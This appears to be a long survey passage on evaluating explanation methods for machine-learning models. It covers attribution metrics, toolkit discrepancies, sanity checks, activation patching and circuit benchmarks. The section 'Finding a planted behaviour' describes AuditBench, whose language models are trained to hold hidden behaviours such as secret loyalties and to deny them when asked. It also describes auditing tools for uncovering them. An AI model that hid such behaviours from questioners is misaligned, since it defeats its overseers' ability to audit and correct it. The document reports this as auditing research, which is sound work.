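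The bank's explanation can be correct in this sense and still be useless to an auditor. It explains why one woman's score differs from another's, but the auditor wants to know whether the score would change if the bank recorded a different sex, and one more query would show that. This reply works only if the person who needs the answer chooses the question before anyone has seen the results.

Judging whether an attribution is correct requires a question about the model's behaviour, such as whether an extra £4,000 of income would have changed the decision. That question has a definite answer, and different methods can be right or wrong about it. Asking for the Shapley value with a particular baseline also has a definite answer, but only because the question names the method. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from a concrete task, like the income question. For some tasks, a few queries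 to the model may answer the question without any attribution.

Many people who ask for an explanation don't have a precise question in mind. A refused applicant who wants to know "the main reasons" hasn't decided whether to be compared with the average applicant or with the most similar successful one. Someone has to choose the comparison for them, and mathematics can't determine which choice is fair.

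### Checking whether a disagreement is real

Practitioners often see methods disagree, and a toolkit's default settings can be enough to cause it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes four steps for deciding whether a disagreement means anything:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as the probability of the same class, and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare how they treat absent features, marginal or conditional, and which baseline they use.
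3. Measure each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses many more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps have not explained it.

If the gap between the TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP attributions for age in the German Credit forest remained after the first three steps, it would indicate a fault in the software, because both methods would then be computing the same quantity.

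Other pairs of methods can pass all the checks and still differ without either being at fault. On x₁·x₂² with a baseline of zeros, occlusion gives (2, 2) and Shapley values give (1, 1), even though both explain the same output, use the same features and baseline, and have no approximation error. Here the disagreement does carry information about the model. By GRANITE's theorem, two such methods can differ only if the features interact, and the gap of 1 is half of the joint effect. A user who ran only one of them would not have learned about the interaction.

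## Whether the scores rank methods reliably

Two methods can give different explanations without either being wrong, but a user who has to report one explanation still needs to choose. Libraries such as Quantus score each explanation against the model's behaviour, and the user can then choose the method with the best score. This works only if the ranking depends more on the explanations than on the choice of test, its settings or chance.

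### When the test resembles the method

As Rawal and colleagues argue, a test on altered inputs favours whichever method fits those inputs best, so the ranking can change when the inputs do.

The earlier infidelity example, f = x₁·x₂² at (2, 1) with a baseline of zeros, shows where the ranking changes. Suppose each trial sets either one feature to zero, chosen at random, or both. If q is the share of trials that remove both, and a₁ and a₂ are the features' whole contributions (for the gradient, slope times input), the score is

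(1 − q) · ½[(a₁ − 2)² + (a₂ − 2)²] + q · (a₁ + a₂ − 2)²

| Method | q = 0 | q = 10% | q = 20% | q = 50% | q = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Shapley values | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.11 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Gradient | 2 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 9 | 16 |
| Best possible | 0 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

Occlusion gets a perfect score in the first column because the test there removes only single features, which is the effect occlusion measures. Shapley values score better once q, the share of trials that remove both features, exceeds one in five. The best possible attribution gives each feature 2(1 + q)/(1 + 3q), which falls from occlusion's value of 2 to the Shapley value of 1 as q rises from 0 to 1, although the model and the input stay the same. The gradient comes last in every column, but it would come first if the test made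 very small changes to the features.

The bottom row is also a useful baseline for judging scores. At q = 20%, no attribution can score below 0.40, so a score of 0.8 is twice the minimum. Comparing it with zero would make the explanation look worse than it is.

Rawal and colleagues extend the argument to PGI, which adds noise to the top-ranked features and measures how much the output changes. Their claim that PGI is otherwise interchangeable with LIME's fit is too strong. Take f = x₁² + 0.1x₂ at (0, 0), with noise of standard deviation 1. The best straight-line fit has slopes of 0 and 0.1, so a LIME-style method ranks x₂ first. But noise in x₁ changes the output by 1 on average, while noise in x₂ changes it by only 0.08, so PGI gives a higher score to the explanation that ranks x₁ first. A weaker version of the argument still holds. With k = 1, a method that adds the same noise to each feature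 in turn and ranks features by the average change gets the highest possible PGI.

Sometimes the same researchers design both the method and the score. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites one such score, Robustness-Sᵣ, which is the smallest change to a chosen set of features that makes the model misclassify the input. The paper that introduced Robustness-Sᵣ also introduced GreedyAS, a method that searches for the features with the best Robustness-Sᵣ, so GreedyAS should do well on that score whatever its other merits. Feature ablation leads on the faithfulness estimate in Pereira and colleagues' benchmark for a similar reason.

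A test can fairly favour one method. If a lender wants to know what happens when a single field of an application is missing, occlusion measures that and should score best. But that score doesn't show that occlusion is more faithful in general. A user who can specify the relevant changes exactly doesn't need to compare methods, because least squares directly gives the best attribution for those changes.

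### One metric in four implementations

The same metric name can refer to several different tests. Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, used three methods, including saliency (a gradient map), to explain a network's classification of one handwritten digit. They then computed the infidelity metric for each explanation in the original research code and in each of three toolkits, all with default settings.

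| Implementation | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Saliency | Saliency ÷ Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 | 8.3 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 | 216 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 | 1.3 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 | 5.9 |

The last column ranges from 1.3 to 216, so the implementations differ in more than their units. A difference in units alone would change every score in a row by the same factor, and the column would be constant. Le and colleagues attribute the differences to the toolkits' default perturbations, which means each of the four programs ran a different test under the same name.

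The three methods ranked in the same order each time, and Le and colleagues conclude that comparisons within one toolkit remain useful. The evidence for this is slight, since it comes from a single digit. The Saliency map for that digit was visibly noisier than the other two, so almost any reasonable test might have put it last. Integrated Gradients and GradientShap scored only 3% apart in Quantus, and another digit could easily have reversed their order.

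The toolkits have had several releases since, so these figures are out of date. But scores can still differ wherever two programs have different defaults, and a published infidelity score means little without the toolkit's version and settings, which Le and colleagues ask researchers to report. They also found that Captum's "Sensitivity" and Quantus's "Avg-Sensitivity" were the same metric despite their different names.

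### How a threshold can change the order

Some scores require the user to turn a heatmap into a yes-or-no mask by keeping only the pixels above a threshold. In *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Aksoy (2025) tested how much the threshold matters. She trained a network to recognise melanoma in photographs of skin, explained 500 of its predictions with seven methods, and measured how well each mask overlapped with an outline of the lesion. The overlap is the area the mask and the outline share, divided by the total area they cover. XRAI, in the first row, scores whole regions of an image using Integrated Gradients.

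| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

LIME ranks fourth at the lowest threshold, second at the middle one and first at the highest, although its score never changes. The two methods missing from the table score below LIME at every threshold. LIME's constant score means its maps contained essentially two values, so they were apparently already masks. The other methods produced graded maps, which shrink as the threshold rises. The ranking changes because it compares masks with graded maps.

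Aksoy's claim that the choice of threshold can alter rankings by more than 200 percentage points is based on differences in score, not rank. She compares the score of plain Integrated Gradients at each threshold with a summary score over all thresholds. The summary is 33% lower than the score at 0.3 and 203% higher than the score at 0.7. The second difference is so large mainly because the score at 0.7 is close to zero. Integrated Gradients ranked last at all three thresholds.

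To avoid choosing a single threshold, she computes the overlap at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the curve. XRAI then comes first with 0.184 and LIME second with 0.141. However, each map must first be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which is also an arbitrary choice. A single extreme pixel can push the rest of a map towards zero, so that the map scores poorly at most thresholds even if it ranks the pixels well.

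The study also covers only one dataset and one network. Overlap with a lesion, like other localisation scores, does not measure faithfulness. Still, many faithfulness tests also require a cut-off, such as the k in PGI, and a user can check for the same problem by computing the scores at several values of k.

### Testing the metrics themselves

Researchers can't check a metric against correct scores, because they would need correct explanations to compute them. But they can check whether it behaves sensibly. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, present MetaQuantus, a program that disturbs the input or the model's parameters and recomputes the scores. It tests two requirements:

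- *Resilience to noise.* After a disturbance too small to change the predicted class, a metric's scores should stay about the same, and it should rank the explanation methods in the same order.
- *Reactivity.* After a disturbance large enough to change the predicted class, the scores should change, and they should get worse.

Each of the two requirements has one measure for the scores and one for the ranking. All four measures run from 0 to 1, and their average is the metric's overall result. Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics on several image datasets. The table shows six of them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The middle column gives the share of ranks that stayed the same after a small disturbance, with one figure for disturbing the input and another for disturbing the model.

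| Metric | What it measures | Ranks unchanged | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping | faithfulness | 0.71, 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Faithfulness correlation | faithfulness | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Max-sensitivity | stability | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Parameter randomisation | dependence on the model | 0.97, 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Pointing game | overlap with the object | 0.90, 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Complexity | spread of the attribution | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.56 |

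Faithfulness correlation removes random groups of features and correlates the change in output with the sum of their attributions. In the ImageNet test, which ranked three explanation methods, it preserved the ranking no better than chance after a disturbance that left the prediction unchanged. A random shuffle of three methods would keep each one's rank a third of the time. The random choice of feature groups may explain part of this result, in which case using more groups would help. Pixel-flipping, a deletion test, did much better but still changed more than a quarter of the ranks.

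The ranks all stayed the same under the Complexity metric, but it measures only how widely an attribution spreads over the pixels, which a program can compute without running the model. Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric need not be valid. The pointing game checks whether the highest attribution falls on the object. Its score should get worse after a large disturbance, but it did so in only about 20% of comparisons on one of the two tests and under 3% on the other. Hedström and colleagues suggest that when the object fills much of the photograph, even a poor explanation is likely to hit it.

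They also report that no metric reached the ideal overall result of 1, but the way MetaQuantus measures resilience makes 1 almost impossible to achieve. It uses a statistical test to compare the scores before and after a small disturbance, then averages the p-values. When two sets of scores differ only by symmetrical noise, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. A very good metric would therefore get about 0.5 on that measure and at most about 0.88 overall. The ranking measures are easier to interpret.

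Other studies found that metrics also disagree with one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly, and the top method on one metric was often the lowest on another. In an example from Hedström and colleagues that used digits pasted onto photographs, the gradient ranked first of three methods on one faithfulness metric and last on another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that researchers should use several metrics and report where they disagree.

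A metric's ranking can also depend on the model. Kiourti and colleagues trained two versions of each of three image networks, stopping one version after one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, the accurate version classified 84% of images correctly and the weaker one 57%. Integrated Gradients ranked last for stability on the accurate version and fourth on the weaker one, as measured by a sensitivity score.

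Kiourti and colleagues see this as a fault, because the score partly measures how well the network has learned to treat similar images alike. They also found that noise of at most 0.05 per pixel, too small to alter an image much, made a network misclassify about half the copies of one image. With a limit of 0.06, it misclassified 85%. Their own score uses only copies for which the model's output for the predicted class stays close to the original, so that it does not penalise explanations for changing along with the prediction. This score gave the same order for the accurate and weak networks on all three datasets.

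However, a consistent ranking is not necessarily correct. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the input, so it is likely to look stable on almost any network. It came second for stability in these tests but had the lowest faithfulness. A user also wants to explain one particular network, and a different method may be the most stable for that network.

Results on one dataset may not carry over to another. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) examined groups of models with similar accuracy. Explanations failed its faithfulness check 6% of the time on California house prices but 20 to 26% of the time on wine quality, where the 11 chemical features are correlated. On the wine data, the rank correlation between SHAP's attributions and the models' sensitivity to each feature ranged from 0.20 to 0.35 across models. Random attributions had a correlation of about zero, so the check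 detected real information in SHAP's rankings.

### AXE on models that mislead LIME and SHAP

Rawal and colleagues designed AXE to avoid circularity by using only real data. It scores an explanation by how well the top-ranked features identify other people who received the same prediction. They tested it on ten models whose predictions depend on sex or race but which cause LIME or SHAP to highlight a harmless feature instead. The models used the German Credit and COMPAS datasets and a set of crime statistics for US communities.

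For each model, the researchers wrote by hand an accurate explanation that ranked sex or race first and misleading ones that ranked a decoy feature first. A metric passed if it scored the accurate explanation above every misleading one. AXE passed in all ten cases and PGI in seven. PGU, which adds noise to all the lower-ranked features, passed in three.

PGI failed three times, each by a clear margin. On one COMPAS model, the faithful explanation scored 0.006 and the misleading one 0.035. PGU failed seven times, often with gaps too small to separate the explanations reliably. Some gaps were as small as 0.002, and two failures involved a tie with a decoy. With only one feature in the top group, PGU perturbs all the others at once, so similar scores are unsurprising.

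PGI correctly measured how these models respond to altered inputs, which differs from how they respond to real ones. AXE's result is the one that matters to the people affected by the models' decisions, because their records are real. The experiment is strong evidence that AXE resists this kind of deception, but the task suited AXE unusually well. On real records, each model's decision depended on a single feature, and AXE used only the top feature of each explanation, so the honest explanation was bound to score close to 1.

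| Dataset | Sex or race first | Decoy first | Another feature first |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.990–1.000 | 0.680–0.690 | 0.617–0.622 |
| COMPAS | 0.956–0.992 | 0.731–0.761 | 0.527–0.534 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.955–1.000 | 0.755–0.765 | 0.781–0.793 |

The last two columns concern features that the models didn't use on real records, yet the scores range from 0.53 to 0.79. A user comparing only misleading explanations might think 0.76 is a good score. AXE picked out the honest explanation because it was among the candidates, but a set of real explanations from LIME and SHAP might not include an honest one.

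Correlated features cause a more serious problem. In the earlier four-cluster example, AXE gave a perfect score to a feature that the model ignored, and it can even prefer such a feature to one that the model uses. Suppose a model adds an applicant's wages and rental income, both measured from their averages, and approves the loan if the sum is above zero. The data also contain a column for total income, which the model never reads. If wages and rent are independent and vary equally (say, both follow a normal distribution), the scores for the top feature are roughly:

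| Top feature | Does the model use it? | AXE | PGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | yes | 0.75 | above zero |
| Total income | no | 1.00 | zero |

Applicants with similar total income nearly always get the same decision, while applicants with similar wages often don't, because their rents differ. AXE therefore gives its best score to an explanation that names total income, a column the model doesn't use. If an applicant corrected an error in that column, the decision would stay the same.

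PGI gets this case right and fails on some of the deceptive models, while AXE does the reverse. Using both is more informative than using either alone, and a conflict between them suggests looking more closely at correlated features or unusual behaviour on altered inputs.

### Telling similar models apart

A follow-up by Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, applies AXE to choosing between models. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly for different reasons. A bank with two equally accurate models would want to know if one relies on sex, and the paper argues that explanations, and the scores used to evaluate them, should reveal such differences.

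The AXE paper criticises metrics that compare an explanation with a linear model's coefficients. If two models have coefficients of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3), the order and signs are the same, so all six agreement measures give any explanation the same score for both. This objection is fair, but a related one applies to AXE, which uses only the order of the features. Attributions of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) therefore get the same score on a given model.

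The paper's evidence for AXE is the same ten-model experiment, so it adds an argument but no new test. The argument is also limited by how AXE works. Suppose one model approves every man and no women, another approves everyone in certain occupations, and occupation matches sex for 950 of 1,000 applicants. With enough neighbours and equal groups, an explanation that puts sex first scores 1 for the first model and 0.95 for the second. The difference comes entirely from the 50 applicants the models treat differently. If occupation matched sex for everyone, the two sets of stored predictions would be identical, and AXE would give every explanation the same score for both models.

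### Choosing a score for a purpose

Better software could make rankings more stable and less dependent on default settings, but some disagreement would remain even if every program worked perfectly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others.

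A small model shows the conflict between the last two. Let f = 0.8 if feature A or B (or both) is present, plus 0.2 if C is present. For an input with all three, f = 1. In one explanation, A is the most important feature, and in another, C is.

| Explanation | Fall when only that feature remains (sufficiency, low is better) | Fall when that feature is removed (comprehensiveness, high is better) |
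|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank A and C differently, though neither score contains an error. Sufficiency ranks A higher because A alone is nearly enough to support the prediction, while comprehensiveness ranks C higher because B makes up for the loss of A.

Shanklin and colleagues attribute such conflicts to the vagueness of faithfulness. A faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but "A matters most" could mean that A is enough for the prediction or that the prediction depends on A. They rewrite eight common metrics, including PGI and insertion, in terms of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. The user then has to justify those choices by the explanation's purpose.

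US lenders that refuse credit must send the applicant a notice stating the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley value, comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. Their illustration used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line, since the notice should tell applicants where they fell short. One of the two example methods in the official guidance supports this, because it compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark.

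It is less clear whether Shapley values are the right way to rank the reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall if the applicant corrects it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
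| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and enquiries. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, correcting the error would help more than fixing either stated reason, but nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check for it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when at least one of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement rule. They ask anyone who uses the Shapley ranking to explain why shares of responsibility should decide which reasons an applicant sees.

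## Whether access to the model's internals makes an explanation easier to check

Most of the tests so far change a model's inputs and record its outputs. Someone who has the model's code and parameters can also stop a prediction halfway, change a number inside the network and let the calculation finish. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithm a network has learned, value this as a check that inputs and outputs alone can't provide. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out a mathematical theory for such work, warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

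The opposing view is that an explanation only has to account for the model's behaviour. If a bank replaced its network with another that gave the same output for every application, its decisions would stay the same, so it is hard to see why the explanations should change.

### Two networks with the same outputs

Sundararajan and colleagues turned this view into a formal requirement called implementation invariance. If two networks give equal outputs for every input, an attribution method must give them identical attributions. They argue that attribution means assigning credit or blame for the output to the inputs, and that this definition doesn't refer to how the network is built. The requirement also matters in practice because a network with more parameters than it needs can compute the same function with different parameter values, and the starting point of training may determine which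 values it ends up with.

Their example uses ReLU neurons, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two functions are equal everywhere, and at the input (3, 1) both return 1. With a baseline of zeros, the attributions are:

| Method | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
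| DeepLift | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

DeepLift passes credit backwards, multiplying it at each neuron by the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its input. In f, the last ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so DeepLift halves the contributions of x₁ and x₂ from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the threshold of 1 is inside the first ReLU, whose input rises from −1 to 2 and output from 0 to 2. This ratio of 2/3 reduces x₁'s contribution from 3 to 2, while x₂'s contribution stays at −1.

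Implementation invariance doesn't separate model-agnostic from model-specific methods. Integrated Gradients needs the network's derivatives, but these depend only on the function the network computes. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SHAP and SmoothGrad are also implementation invariant, while DeepLift and LRP aren't. The branch-count version of TreeSHAP isn't either, since it swapped two attributions when the tree tested its features in the other order.

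The requirement suits attributions, which are about inputs, but it is less suitable for an engineer editing a network. To remove the threshold of 1, the engineer would have to edit the last neuron in f but the first in g, and an explanation that was the same for both networks wouldn't show which neuron to edit. Also, no one can confirm that two language models give equal outputs for every prompt. Models that agree on a thousand prompts may differ on the next one, and examining their internals might reveal that difference before a user finds it.

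### Scrambling the parameters

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations depend on what an image network has learned. They replaced the network's parameters with random values and compared the heatmaps from before and after. In one version they randomized the layers cumulatively, from the output layer down to the input, and in another they randomized one layer at a time. They also trained new networks on shuffled labels, to more than 95% accuracy on the training data, and compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

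The gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially when the parameters did. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU, barely changed even when the whole network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's heatmap by Grad-CAM's, also barely changed. Both produced maps much like those of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in a picture without using any model.

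Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. With the signs included, the rank correlation between the original and new attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps still looked alike when the signs were ignored, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomization. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the input image stays visible in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

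Later papers disputed how much a failure proves. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome depends on how one randomises the parameters. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attributed failures to the choice of task. If a picture contains a single digit on a black background, even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, and a correct heatmap would then look the same before and after training.

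They therefore designed tasks where trained and untrained networks should respond to different things. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one, so it passed. The evidence is mainly example images, but they are enough to show that the original failure depended partly on the task.

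Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the test to rank methods. The usual score rewards low similarity between the two maps, so random noise gets an almost perfect score because two noise maps have nothing in common. They also showed that scrambling the top layers can leave much of a network's behaviour intact. When they scrambled a layer in a network with skip connections, which copy values past the layer, the outputs still correlated strongly with the originals. A faithful heatmap should then stay similar too. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the gradient on the scrambling test but much better on a deletion test.

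Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether the explanation responds to the parameters at all. A pass is weak evidence, since a program that used the parameters only to seed a random number generator would pass. A failure is more informative, provided that the scrambling changed what the network does. Even a method that passes can make plain mistakes. On the network f above, Guided Backpropagation always gives x₂ a score of zero, although raising x₂ from 0 to 1 when x₁ = 3 lowers the output from 2 to 1.

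A similar check raised doubts about sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for interpreting language models. They split a model's internal values into many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each has a recognisable meaning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied them to trained and random versions of the Pythia language models. In many settings, the usual scores for the features' interpretability were about the same for both versions. They recommend routinely including a random model for comparison.

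### Activation patching

Scrambling shows only whether an explanation depends on the network, while activation patching tests a specific claim about what one part of the network does. An activation is the value that a part produces for a given input. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) defines patching as replacing an activation from one prompt with the activation that the same part produced for another.

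For example, suppose someone claims that a language model adds numbers as children learn to, and that certain neurons store whether to carry the one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such claims, describe this test:

1. Run the model on 17 + 25. It answers 42, and the ones digits require a carry.
2. Run it on 30 + 47, which requires no carry, and save the activations of those neurons.
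3. Run 17 + 25 again, but overwrite the neurons with the saved values.
4. Read the answer. If the neurons store the carry and nothing else, it should be 32.

An answer of 42 would suggest that the neurons don't matter here, and an answer of 77 would suggest that they hold the whole result. Queries alone are not enough for this test. Changing 25 to 22 would remove the carry too, but it would also change the ones digit.

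Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used patching on questions that need two steps. For example, to name Scar as the villain in *The Lion King*, the model first has to work out that the question is about Simba. The idea came from the company Goodfire, which had changed a large model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons. In three smaller models, Yavuz selected 12 neurons per question and replaced their activations with the ones they had when the model answered only the first step. The model then preferred the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

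Activations from an unrelated question typically removed 85 to 92% of the model's preference for the correct answer, so part of the effect came from disrupting the model. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the 12 neurons carry the first-step answer.

The replacement value matters as much here as the baseline does for attributions. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities, and the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%. When the same neurons took their values from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. Their activations hardly varied between questions (the typical value was 2.53 and the typical deviation 0.12). Setting them to zero had therefore removed a nearly constant signal that the model relied on for every question, and there was no sign that this signal concerned any particular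 city. A comparison with random neurons would not have exposed the problem, because zeroing random neurons had almost no effect.

### Toolkits for language models

TransformerLens and nnsight are the two main libraries for reading and overwriting activations. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes a trade-off between them. TransformerLens rebuilds each model in its own code, so the same command works on all of them, but someone has to adapt every new architecture by hand, and the rebuilt model's numbers can differ slightly from the original's. nnsight runs the original model, but the names of the parts differ from model to model. Dumas's library, nnterp, adds common names on top of nnsight for more than 50 models from 16 families and includes tests of whether a user's own model works with it.

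*CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that neither TransformerLens nor nnsight supplies standard tasks or a standard way to score results. Its toolkit provides both for circuits, the subsets of a network's parts and connections that carry out a task. Users can run several circuit-finding methods on their own examples and compare the results. Inseq, a library for text-generating models, and Captum's language-model tools are more like the toolkits for tables and images, because they attribute generated words to words in the prompt.

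A shared format makes it easy to compare numbers that mean different things, as it did for SHAP and LIME. The logit lens converts the values at a middle layer into word probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. This shows what information is present, while patching shows whether changing a part affects the answer. *reward-lens* (2026), a toolkit for models that score other models' answers, separates the two by returning observations and patching results as different types of object, but both types have the same layout, so a user can still plot them together with one line of code.

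### Benchmarks for circuits and variables

Researchers can also build transformers whose algorithm they know. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, translates a short program directly into a transformer's parameters. InterpBench contains transformers trained to follow a chosen circuit, which makes their parameters more like those of ordinary models. Mueller and colleagues point out that InterpBench's tasks are fairly simple because people designed the circuits by hand.

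Their own benchmark, MIB, includes one model of the InterpBench kind, but otherwise uses ordinary language models such as GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, whose correct circuits nobody knows. For these it measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when patching replaces everything outside it:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the gap between the logits of two competing answers, and "empty" means patching has replaced every part. If the gap is 5 for the model, 1 for the empty circuit and 4 for the circuit under test, faithfulness is 0.75. The final score is the average distance between faithfulness and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower is better.

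The table covers sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The first column of scores is for the model with a known circuit and gives the chance that a method ranks a connection inside that circuit above one outside it.

| Method | Known circuit (high is better) | GPT-2 (low is better) | Qwen-2.5 (low is better) |
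|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Attribution patching estimates the effect of each patch by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient, which takes much less compute than running every patch. Running every patch gives the exact effects, but it did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they could run it on fewer examples, and because the effect of replacing one connection may not predict the effect of replacing many. Reversing its ranking would have scored 0.72, so its errors seem systematic rather than due to a lack of information.

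The method in the fourth row replaces activations with their average instead of values from another prompt. It scores worse on both ordinary models, which Mueller and colleagues expected because their evaluation also uses values from other prompts. It scores slightly better on the known circuit, where the evaluation doesn't involve patching. That result comes from one small circuit, but it fits the earlier finding that methods score better on tests that resemble them.

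MIB's second track tests how well methods find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carry in addition. The score is the share of patches after which the model gives the answer that the proposed algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search, which looks for directions in a layer's activations, did best. This is unsurprising because it trains directly on the score. For the position of the correct answer in multiple-choice science questions, it averaged 76% across the layers of Gemma-2, compared with 63% for selected neurons and 54% for features from a sparse autoencoder. For the carry, every method was at chance on Gemma-2 and only a little above it on Llama 3.1. These models may not use a carry, or they may store it in a form that the methods can't find.

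### Finding a planted behaviour

Some newer tests measure whether a tool helps someone discover what a model does, without reference to the circuit. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, and each set's score is the share of behaviours the agent discovers with it.

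Tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only query the model. The most effective ones used other language models to write a wide variety of prompts. This is good evidence that access to the internals doesn't automatically make auditing easier. But the task suits querying, because a planted behaviour shows up in the outputs once the auditor finds the right prompt. Reading the internals might be more useful for a behaviour with a very rare trigger.

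Models that had learned a planted behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which scores tools in a similar way, warns that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally.

As with planted signals in tables, the model may not have learned what its developers intended. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them, and kept only the seven that showed their intended behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. A tool that reported little about one of the other six could be marked down for an answer that was close to right.

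### Several internal accounts of one network

The main objection to internal explanations is that many different ones can pass the same causal tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to list every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and an average of 536 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

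They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent the steps of each. A network could compute XOR as "either but not both", for example, or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both algorithms they tried passed the patching test perfectly, in 159 different placements altogether.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of valid readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Many of the readings may be near-duplicates, since circuits that differ by a single connection are counted separately, but that doesn't explain how two different algorithms could both pass.

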